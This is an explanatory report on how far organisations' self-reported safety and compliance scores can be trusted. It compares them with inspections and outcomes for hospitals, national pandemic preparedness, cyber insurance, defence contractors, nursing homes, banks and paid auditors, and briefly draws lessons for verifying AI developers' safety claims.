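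Five Florida hospitals in the Tenet chain sued Leapfrog. According to Healthcare Dive, their answers on the four measures earned them 370 out of 400 points in 2021, but they received 60 under the new rule. That rule dealt with missing forms, so the lower score did not reflect what had happened on the wards. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the grades were deceptive and ordered Leapfrog to remove them.

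Leapfrog has appealed. Binder argued in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare Lawsuit Decision* (2026) that the rule probably had not changed the hospitals' overall grades, and that other data showed the hospitals were harming patients. The judge found no conclusive answer on whether the rule had made a meaningful difference, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*. Florida's attorney general has since sued Leapfrog over the same kind of scoring (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*).

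A failure to report may still be informative. In the early data on heart attacks, hospitals that did not report had the highest death rate of the three groups. But the Florida hospitals said they had stopped reporting because of strain from the Covid-19 pandemic, and a rater who assumes the worst about every missing answer will sometimes be wrong.

### Countries that score their own preparedness

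Governments fill in a similar checklist for epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, each country must report every year to the World Health Organization (WHO) on its capacity to prevent, detect and respond to the international spread of disease. For years the WHO had only these self-assessments. After the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, it added a voluntary external evaluation, in which a team of foreign and domestic experts scores the country on many of the same items.

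Some countries completed both assessments in the same year, so their scores can be compared directly. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by WHO staff, compares 108 such pairs from 93 countries. It converts the five levels used by both tools to a 100-point scale, on which each level is worth 20 points. On average, countries scored themselves 13 points higher than the evaluators did.

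| Period | Pairs of assessments | Average excess of the self-score |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

(The other three pairs date from the 18 months in between, when the pandemic stopped most evaluations.)

The gap therefore shrank from a full level to less than a third of a level. Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute much of this to better forms. The earliest self-assessment did not use five levels, while recent editions describe what a country must have in place to reach each one. The researchers suspect that part of the original gap arose because officials counted a capacity as present if it existed on paper, while evaluators asked whether it worked. The hand-hygiene question had the same ambiguity, and more exact wording seems to have reduced it here.

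Some of the improvement may not be real. Different countries took part in each period, and a country that had just received its external scores could have copied them into its own form later that year. By 2022–2023, the self-reported and external scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of 28 items. But with only 22 pairs, a moderate difference could easily be missed.

Inflated scores can still be useful for comparing countries. If every government added exactly 13 points to its score, neither the ranking nor the correlation with any outcome would change. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* and health coverage found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between self-scores and external scores, depending on the item, so countries that rated themselves highly tended to get high external scores too.

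How much to trust a self-score also depends on how high it is. Bishowkarma and colleagues found that the two assessments agreed best when their average was below 40 or above 80, and worst in between. This is partly because two scores can't differ much when their average is near either end of the scale. The researchers still conclude that low scores indicate real gaps. An official has little reason to falsely report that the country cannot trace an outbreak, except perhaps to attract aid.

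### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Every country faced Covid-19, so researchers could compare these scores with outcomes. Most of the research uses the Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, just before the pandemic. Outside researchers compile the index, so it is not a self-assessment, but it draws on the WHO's external evaluations. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a 2020 study, found a correlation of 0.82 between the index and those evaluations. If this index failed to predict deaths, self-scores would be unlikely to do better.

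The index had ranked the United States first in the world, but more than a million Americans later died of Covid-19. In early results, up to July 2020, countries with higher scores had more reported deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations.

That pattern changed with time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the United Kingdom and the major European Union countries. The correlation between the index and Covid-19 deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was -0.55 by July 2021. Whether better preparedness scores appeared to go with more deaths or fewer therefore depended on when the index was tested, even though the countries and their scores were the same.

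Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries more carefully, using data up to September 2021. They estimated total infections, including people who were never tested, and the share of infected people who died. They then adjusted for factors a government could not quickly change, such as the age of the population, which alone explained almost half of the variation in the share who died. Preparedness indices, including the Global Health Security Index, had no meaningful association with either result, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

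A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in a normal year, whether or not they were recorded as Covid-19 deaths. After adjusting for national income and the ages of each country's people, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, which summarised the work, suggested that earlier analyses had gone wrong because the better-prepared countries also kept better records.

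Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) showed how much the results depend on the records. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, they calculated how the death rate changed with each extra 10% on the index, again allowing for income. A death rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths in better-prepared countries.

| Deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case | Ratio per extra 10% on the index | 95% confidence interval |
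|---|---:|---:|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for under-counting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for under-counting and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

An apparent 3% increase in deaths becomes a 10% decrease, although the final interval only just reaches no effect. The decrease was larger in the first 100 days, at 16% (a ratio of 0.84), and larger still, at 27% (0.73), for the part of the WHO's external evaluations that covers detecting outbreaks.

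Both corrections are reasonable, because countries with few laboratories miss many of their deaths and rich countries, which score well, have many old people. But the researchers chose them after the outcome was known, and other defensible choices give different results. Bollyky and colleagues had also allowed for age and missed infections, so those adjustments cannot fully explain why the two groups disagree. The 2023 result came from one set of modelled excess deaths and did not hold in two other sets that relied more on official counts. It also used the 2021 edition of the index, whose compilers had seen well over a year of the pandemic. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

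The index probably helped a little in predicting deaths, but much less than its makers and users had hoped. The evidence for countries' self-scores is thinner. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites an earlier result in which a 10% higher capacity score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer outbreaks that threatened to cross borders between 2010 and 2016. Those were mostly smaller and more familiar events than Covid-19. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that studies of both the self-scores and the external scores could not show a clear association with outcomes in the pandemic.

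Incident counts for AI developers, which also depend on how hard each developer looks, have the same weakness as the early Covid-19 figures.

### Cyber-insurance questionnaires

A company that wants insurance against cyberattacks usually has to fill in a questionnaire about its defences, and it files a claim if an attack succeeds. Insurers and brokers therefore have self-reports linked to losses at the same companies, which Leapfrog never had. Claims are also a better record than most. Workers may hide an injury for fear of trouble, but a company that has lost money to an attack has a strong reason to tell its insurer, at least if the loss exceeds its deductible.

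The best-known analysis, *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Analytics Center, 2023), compared customers' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims. Marsh McLennan is a broker that earns money by arranging cyber insurance and advising companies on their defences. The most informative answer was about hardening, in which software automatically applies secure settings to a company's servers and operating systems. Companies that did this were about six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not.

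In the broker's data, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, made a difference only when a company used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all critical data. Even those companies were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. Knowing only that a company said it used multi-factor authentication was therefore little help in predicting incidents. This was a surprise, because insurers had long treated it as one of the most important defences.

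The 24% of customers that said they fixed serious software flaws across the whole company within seven days had about half the risk of the others. About three quarters admitted that they did not, so not every customer felt obliged to claim perfection.

These figures need some discounting. The broker compared many answers, and the strongest of many results is usually partly luck. A company that patches its software in a week probably has a capable security team that does many other things well, so the answer may predict fewer incidents even if patching isn't the cause. That matters to a company deciding what to buy, but much less to an outsider who only wants to know which companies will have incidents. A more awkward problem is that the broker has a commercial interest in showing that its questionnaire works, although it also has reason to want accurate results, because its clients and their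 insurers lose money if the results are wrong.

A company that gives its insurer false answers can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers, it did so only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. A hospital that overstated its safe practices risked a correction from Leapfrog and perhaps some bad publicity, a much smaller penalty than losing cover after an attack.

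### Which answers carry information

The Leapfrog scores' failure to predict outcomes is hard to explain just by the large number of hospitals with full marks. If those hospitals really were the best prepared, the scores should still predict harm to some extent. Suppose that hospitals' true readiness has a correlation of -0.22 with later harm, the average that Beus and colleagues found for safety climate and injuries, and that both follow bell curves. If the survey gives full marks to the best half of hospitals and scores the rest accurately, the correlation only weakens to -0.19. With 90% of hospitals at full marks, it is still -0.11. Nearly all of the remaining predictive power comes from the low scores, so the survey can't help a patient choose between two hospitals with full marks.

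Inflated answers do more harm because they mix unsafe organisations in with safe ones. Suppose 40 of 100 hospitals follow a practice and 60 do not, and serious infections break out at 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. If every hospital answers truthfully, the survey shows that difference. But if 50 of the 60 falsely claim to follow the practice, seven of the 90 hospitals that say yes will have an outbreak, or about 8%. The other ten still have a 10% rate, or one outbreak. With only ten hospitals in that group, researchers could not tell 8% from 10%, and the practice would appear useless even though it halves the risk.

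A table of self-reported scores doesn't show whether perfect answers are accurate or inflated. To find out, someone has to check a sample of those answers, as inspectors have done with some of the cyber-security scores that US defence contractors give themselves.

The wording of a question affects how easy it is to inflate the answer. "Do you repair serious flaws within seven days?" has a time limit, so a reviewer can use a company's own logs to disprove a false answer. A hospital can say that it has a hand-washing protocol without anyone checking whether staff wash their hands. Self-assessments on the WHO's forms became more consistent with outside evaluations as the forms' levels became more exact. But precise wording is not enough, because the practice also has to be one that prevents the outcome in question. Whether a hospital has a computerised prescribing system is about as specific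 and checkable as a question can be, yet Qian and colleagues found no relation between having one and surgical deaths.

The wording of a question could determine whether an AI developer's answer reveals a gap in its safeguards. While Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on its contractors' traffic, the company could truthfully have told a customer that it had such filters. If the customer had asked what share of all traffic the filters covered, a correct answer would have revealed the gap.

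## Self-given scores compared with inspectors' findings

When an organisation and an inspector score the organisation on the same scale, the difference between the two scores shows how wrong the self-score was. US defence contractors provide the starkest examples, because they and the government's inspectors use the same list of computer-security requirements. Researchers have studied much larger samples of nursing homes and banks, checking nursing homes' self-reports against hospital bills and banks' self-reports against unpaid loans.

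### How defence contractors score themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department (DoD), according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Many store sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data about military equipment. To protect it, they must meet the 110 security requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard. These requirements range from controlling who can log in to rehearsing the response to an attack.

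In late 2020 the department began to require a self-assessed score from companies that won new contracts. Under the rules in DoD (2020), a company starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. It subtracts more for a missing safeguard that could lead to more damage.

| Points lost for each unmet requirement | Number of requirements | Most a company can lose |
|---|---:|---:|
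| 5 | 44 | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| None (the written security plan) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 313 |

A company that meets none of the requirements therefore scores 110 - 313 = -203. The security plan has no point value because assessors cannot score a company without one. Companies with similar scores can face different risks. A company that misses all 51 of the lowest-weighted requirements scores 59, and one that misses ten of the highest-weighted scores 60, though the second may be much easier to break into.

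DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of security assessors, explained to contractors that partly meeting a requirement earns no credit, with minor exceptions. Under one exception, a company that uses multi-factor authentication only for remote and administrator logins loses three points instead of five.

The department assigns a confidence level to every score. A self-assessment gets "Low", and the only reason stated in the rules is that the company generated the score itself. For "Medium", government staff review the company's documents and discuss them with the company. For "High", they also watch the safeguards working.

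A "Medium" score is still based mostly on a check of paperwork. In 2022 DIBCAC's Nick DelRosso told contractors that assessors in such a review were not "actually going out and verifying the implementation" (Friedman, 2022, *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*). Assessors would probably miss a safeguard that a company had described well but never switched on.

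Companies can report a score below the maximum of 110. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires them to report the date by which they expect to reach 110, so its drafters evidently assumed that many would score lower.

### What the Inspector General's auditors found

The department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, had begun checking contractors before the scores existed. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen turned out to have no relevant information on their own systems or no current contract. The auditors examined the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them, including weak passwords and known but unfixed software flaws.

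If those nine had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 72% of such contractors had a deficiency. The auditors did not choose them at random, so the figure is only a rough guide. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying security and did not always know which contractors held sensitive information.

Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered ten universities and companies doing military research. The auditors reported that five did not control the use of removable media such as flash drives, four did not enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, and three were slow to find and fix flaws. Only one failed to monitor its network traffic and scan for viruses, and only one had no plan for responding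 to an attack. Most of these contractors therefore had most of the safeguards tested, though the auditors tested only a selection they considered critical.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers five audits of 29 contractors. The auditors made 116 recommendations for correcting the weaknesses. In all five audits, they found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. In October 2023, 24 recommendations about this oversight were still open, some after four years.

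These audits show that a contractor's signature on a contract was poor evidence that it had every required safeguard. They do not show how many contractors lied, because a contractor could be missing a safeguard and still have signed honestly. A bidder had to attest that it complied or would comply, and the rules allowed it to meet some requirements with a plan to implement them later. The auditors also did not publish contractors' self-scores next to their own findings, which is why lawyers focus so closely on the few cases where both are known.

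### LOGZONE and MORSECORP

Two companies that scored themselves at or near the top of the scale later received scores near the bottom. Both paid to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely.

| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP |
|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 110 (October 2021) | 104 (January 2021) |
| Later score | -170 (February 2024) | -142 (July 2022) |
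| Who gave the later score | Government assessors | The company's consultant |
| Gap | 280 points | 246 points |
| Settlement | $507,144 (2026) | $4.6 million (2025) |

LOGZONE, a Huntsville, Alabama, company that managed property and supplies for the Navy, originally gave itself a score of 110 but later scored -170. Sidley's *DOJ reaches $507,144 settlement with defense contractor* (2026) quotes the settlement agreement, which gives the 110 and calls it a "perfect self-assessment score". The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* confirms the -170 but does not mention the 110. The settlement resolves allegations only, and no court has found LOGZONE liable.

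MORSECORP, which worked for the Army and the Air Force, admitted to both scores, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required safeguards at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

Under the scoring rules, LOGZONE's score of -170 means it kept only 33 of the 313 points that a company can lose. The 44 heaviest requirements are worth five points each, so LOGZONE can have met at most six of them in full and must have fallen short on at least 38. The same calculation for MORSECORP gives at least 32 of 44. Neither company can have missed the top score just by misjudging a few borderline items.

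Deteriorating security is unlikely to explain much of the gap between either company's two scores, even though the scores are 28 months apart for LOGZONE and 18 for MORSECORP. The government alleged that LOGZONE lacked required safeguards from May 2021, five months before it claimed a perfect score, and MORSECORP's admission covers the date of its claim.

These enforcement cases show how large a gap can be, but they provide almost no evidence of how common large gaps are. The government publicises a case when it thinks it can recover money, and a large gap makes a false claim easier to prove. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 contractors overstate their scores by 10 points and the other 50 by 250. The average overstatement is 22 points, but if prosecutors pursue only the worst cases, every published gap will be 250. Every published gap would still be 250 if 500 contractors overstated by 250 points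 and the other 500 by 10, although the average would then be 130.

LOGZONE's case depends a little less on this selection. According to Crowell's *Logged Out* (2026), it began with a government assessment, while MORSECORP's began with a whistleblower, so assessors may have found LOGZONE's gap without a tip. But they assess many contractors, and the public learns the scores of only a few.

Friedman reported in March 2022 that DIBCAC planned to review companies that had given themselves "a variety of score levels" and look for patterns. Even document reviews would have shown whether self-given scores of 110 were usually less accurate than scores of 40. The results do not seem to be public.

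### The 2026 survey and the halted inspections

Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors in 2026 for CyberSheath, a company that helps contractors meet the requirements. Their average self-score was 51, up from 33 in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). The 2025 average was the first positive one since the annual survey began. An average of 51 means that a typical contractor admits to many gaps, so these scores don't have the Leapfrog hospital survey's problem of near-universal full marks.

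Meanwhile, the share of contractors with high confidence in their own score fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Only 1% considered themselves fully ready for an assessment.

The scores may have become more accurate even as confidence fell. Many of these companies were preparing for outside inspections due to start in November 2026, and staff who collect evidence for an inspector often discover how much of a score rested on assumption. Companies may also have knowingly inflated their scores to win contracts. The survey contains no inspected scores, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. CyberSheath also benefits commercially if contractors doubt their own assessments.

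In one survey, 63% of contractors that had already undergone a third-party assessment said they had passed on the first attempt, MeriTalk reported, so more than a third had not. Almost all the assessed contractors had paid for outside help, and companies that expect to fail have little reason to volunteer early. If even this group often misjudged its readiness, companies that have never hired an assessor probably do so more often. But a company can fail narrowly, and the pass rate is self-reported.

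The inspections were part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme the department created after the 2019 audit. Its first phase, based on self-assessment, began in November 2025. The second would have required approval from private assessors for many contracts involving sensitive information. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. Its *About CMMC* confirms that the department will enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

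War Department (2026) quotes its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that the programme imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses. Davies also said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Both complaints had some basis. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on its type, and GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

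Contractors sent the department more than 1,100 responses about the programme, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because many of them would have had to pay for the inspections. Davies made the stronger point that the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Self-assessments every three years, which the first phase allows for companies with sensitive information, have the same weakness.

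By late October, a department task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). For now, the department relies mainly on scores that carry "Low" confidence under its own rules for information about most contractors' security.

### Falls in nursing homes

American nursing homes report on their residents' health to the federal government, which publishes some of the results to help families choose a home. One measure is how often residents are seriously injured in a fall. The government also pays most residents' hospital bills through Medicare, so researchers can look for injuries that a hospital treated but the home never reported.

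Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared nursing homes' own reports of falls with hospital claims in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare*. They found 150,828 falls with major injury among residents in claims from 2011 to 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of these on the item used for the public measure, leaving out about 64,000.

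The published figures were also of little use for comparing homes. The correlation between homes' reported fall rates and the rates calculated from hospital claims was only 0.22. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for safety-climate surveys, a home in the better half on reported falls would have a 57% chance of being in the better half on actual falls.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury and Hospitalization Among Their Medicare-Enrolled Residents*, a 2025 study by the health department's inspector general, showed that the problem had persisted. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report their falls. This is partly because leaving out a fall lowers the published rate, but it still means that an unusually low rate may be a sign to families of bad reporting.

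These studies covered nursing homes across the country, whereas the contractor settlements began with suspected cheats, so the studies can show how common under-reporting is. They miss residents who never went to hospital, and billing codes contain errors, but homes' failure to report injuries is a more likely explanation than miscoded bills for tens of thousands of missing fractures and head injuries.

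### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not immediately threaten depositors. International rules introduced in the 2000s allow banks to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital and lend more, so banks benefit from giving themselves good safety scores.

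Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) tested these estimates with German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Germany introduced the rules in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. For a time, the capital requirement for some of a bank's loans depended on its own model, while the regulator set a standard requirement for the others. So the researchers could compare the estimates for both kinds of loan with the defaults that followed.

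For loans under the model-based rules, banks reported lower risk but had more defaults. An earlier version of the paper estimated that there were five to ten more defaults per 1,000 loans than the models had predicted. Under-reporting was greater among banks that stood to gain more from it.

The financial crisis began soon after the change, so banks could have underestimated defaults innocently, because their models were built on data from good years. To account for this, the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year, some from banks using their own models for capital and some from banks under the standard rules. The crisis hit that company whichever bank had lent to it. Default estimates were still lower, and further below actual defaults, when they determined the bank's capital.

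Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported to the regulator as lower risk. This is even harder to explain as an honest mistake, because a bank that believed its own estimates would have had no reason to do it.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in American data. Banks often share a large loan, and each estimates the borrower's risk separately. Banks short of capital tended to estimate lower risk than the other lenders to the same borrower.

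### Why self-scores are too high

An organisation can overstate its safety because it misreads the standard, is too optimistic, or deliberately inflates its score. Readers can't tell which from a single pair of scores, one self-given and one from inspectors. They also need evidence about which items were wrong, what the organisation stood to gain, and what it did when it had to rely on its own judgement.

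If contractors misread the standard, their errors should occur where a requirement is technical or ambiguous. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the use of encryption that has passed a particular federal validation as the requirement contractors most often failed. A company can encrypt all its files with sound software and still fail because that software lacks the certificate. Its staff could easily have answered "yes" in good faith. In an early survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, about 45% of respondents had not read the standard.

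Specialists disagree about the requirements too. In the 2022 audit, a Pentagon research office insisted that one contractor had met the encryption requirement. The auditors replied that the contractor was relying on physical security, which would not stop an insider. Clearer instructions should reduce errors of this kind, as they seem to have done with countries' pandemic self-scores, but they would do little to stop an organisation that understands the question from giving a false answer.

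An optimistic organisation believes its score and acts on it. The contractors that hired an assessor and failed at the first attempt seem to fit this description, because they paid for an examination they would probably have postponed had they expected to fail. Some, though, may have misread the standard. Optimism can also come from counting safeguards that the company has bought or scheduled but not yet put in place. Crowell's lawyers advise contractors to score what they have implemented and leave out "planned or aspirational states".

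The strongest evidence of deliberate inflation is conduct that contradicts the score, such as the German banks' interest rates and MORSECORP's behaviour after July 2022. MORSECORP's original score of 104 might have been an honest mistake, but after its consultant calculated -142, the company left the old score in the government's database for eleven months, until three months after it received a subpoena. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score after a lower third-party result. The company's head of security had already sued, alleging that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply (Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*). The company did not admit that particular allegation in the facts the Justice Department published.

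A settlement alone does not prove that a company inflated its score deliberately. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can be liable for a score it never checked. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score when it had failed to meet most of the highest-weighted requirements. It may have lied, or someone at the small logistics firm may have filled in the form without understanding it. The Navy had paid the company only about $682,000 under the two contracts.

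The nursing-home evidence is mixed on whether homes omit falls deliberately. Homes benefit from a low published fall rate, so some may. But Sanghavi and colleagues found that homes reported 59% of white residents' serious falls and only 46% of other residents', and a difference remained among residents of the same home. Omitting any resident's fall improves a home's figures equally, so deliberate cheating does not explain the difference. Careless record-keeping, worse for some residents than for others, would explain it better.

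How useful the scores are depends on why they are inaccurate. A misreading shared by every company doesn't change their ranking. Deliberate inflation is worse for prediction because it tends to be largest among organisations with the most to gain or hide, such as the banks that were short of capital. The scores may then be least accurate for the organisations most likely to fail.

An AI developer's readiness claim can sometimes be tested, as the banks' estimates were tested against the interest rates, by looking for decisions that depend on the same judgement and require the developer to give something up. OpenAI restricted its internal work on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out a critical capability, which suggests that it believed its warning. Outsiders can rarely see enough of a developer's internal decisions to test a reassuring claim in the same way.

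## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and inspections

Outside auditors may also have a reason to score an organisation too generously, as nursing homes and defence contractors did when they scored themselves. The organisation often chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much this conflict of interest matters.

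### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor certified by the regulator, and the plant and auditor agreed on a fee. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the regulator.

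The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

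### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the usual system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
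- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

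Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| According to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 61% |
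| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. If auditors never failed a plant within the limit, a passing result was correct about 66% of the time under the usual system and 92% under the new rules.

The worst figures under the usual system were for soot and dust. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

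Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters properly for the day. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than a surprise re-check would find. This could explain part of the gap, but not why so many readings were just under the limit. Plants under the new rules also knew the dates, so advance notice probably does not explain the difference between the two groups.

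Pollution also fell, with readings about six months after the last audits averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollutants. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the overall difference. It shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

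The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but it threatened or imposed these penalties in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore increased the risk of these penalties mainly for the dirtiest plants. Where regulators ignore audit reports, better auditing might have no effect on pollution.

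### Which changes mattered

Random allocation shows that the package as a whole worked, but not how much each part contributed, because assignment, central payment and re-checks all began together for the same plants. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

The bonus for accuracy began a year later, and some evidence suggests it helped. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, relative to other plants. However, auditors had also seen the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings before the bonus began, so some may have responded to learning how they had performed.

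The evidence for a separate effect of re-checks is weaker. Among plants under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients, presumably because the auditors realised it could happen again.

In the second year of the study, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The difference therefore can't be explained by the new rules simply attracting more honest auditors. The extra income alone probably doesn't explain it either, since firms could have spent that money on all their audits.

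The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can still invent the readings. If auditors are re-checked but not assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency still attracts business. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### What factory auditors find

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories break rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits.

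*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not affect the results. It also allowed for the number of earlier audits and the size of the audit team. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

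| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---:|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Almost 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more (not statistically significant) |

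Teams with more experienced auditors also found more, although each extra year added less. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

This study had no independent re-checks, so Short and colleagues could not tell whether an audit that listed more violations was more accurate. A strict auditor might list trivial faults that a more experienced one would sensibly ignore. The study was also not an experiment, but the auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it is less likely to have sent particular auditors to the worst factories.

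Audits found about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a much smaller difference than the one in Gujarat. But the same large company, which had a reputation to protect, conducted every audit in this study, and the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit has less influence if it can't switch to a more lenient auditor.

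Auditors found fewer violations at each successive audit of a factory, with 2.8 fewer at the fourth than at the first. A brand that sees only the audit reports cannot tell whether the factories fixed the problems or learned what auditors look for.

### Conditions for truthful auditing

The two studies support some safeguards better than others:

- Someone other than the audited organisation should choose the auditor. Neither study isolates this, but an organisation that can replace a strict auditor can undermine most other safeguards. This applies equally to an AI developer that selects its own assessors.
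- The organisation should not control the auditor's pay, and the fee should cover the cost of the work. Changing only who pays may not achieve much.
- A third party should repeat some of the auditor's work. This deters false reports and also shows how accurate the auditor is, which nobody could learn from the supply-chain reports.
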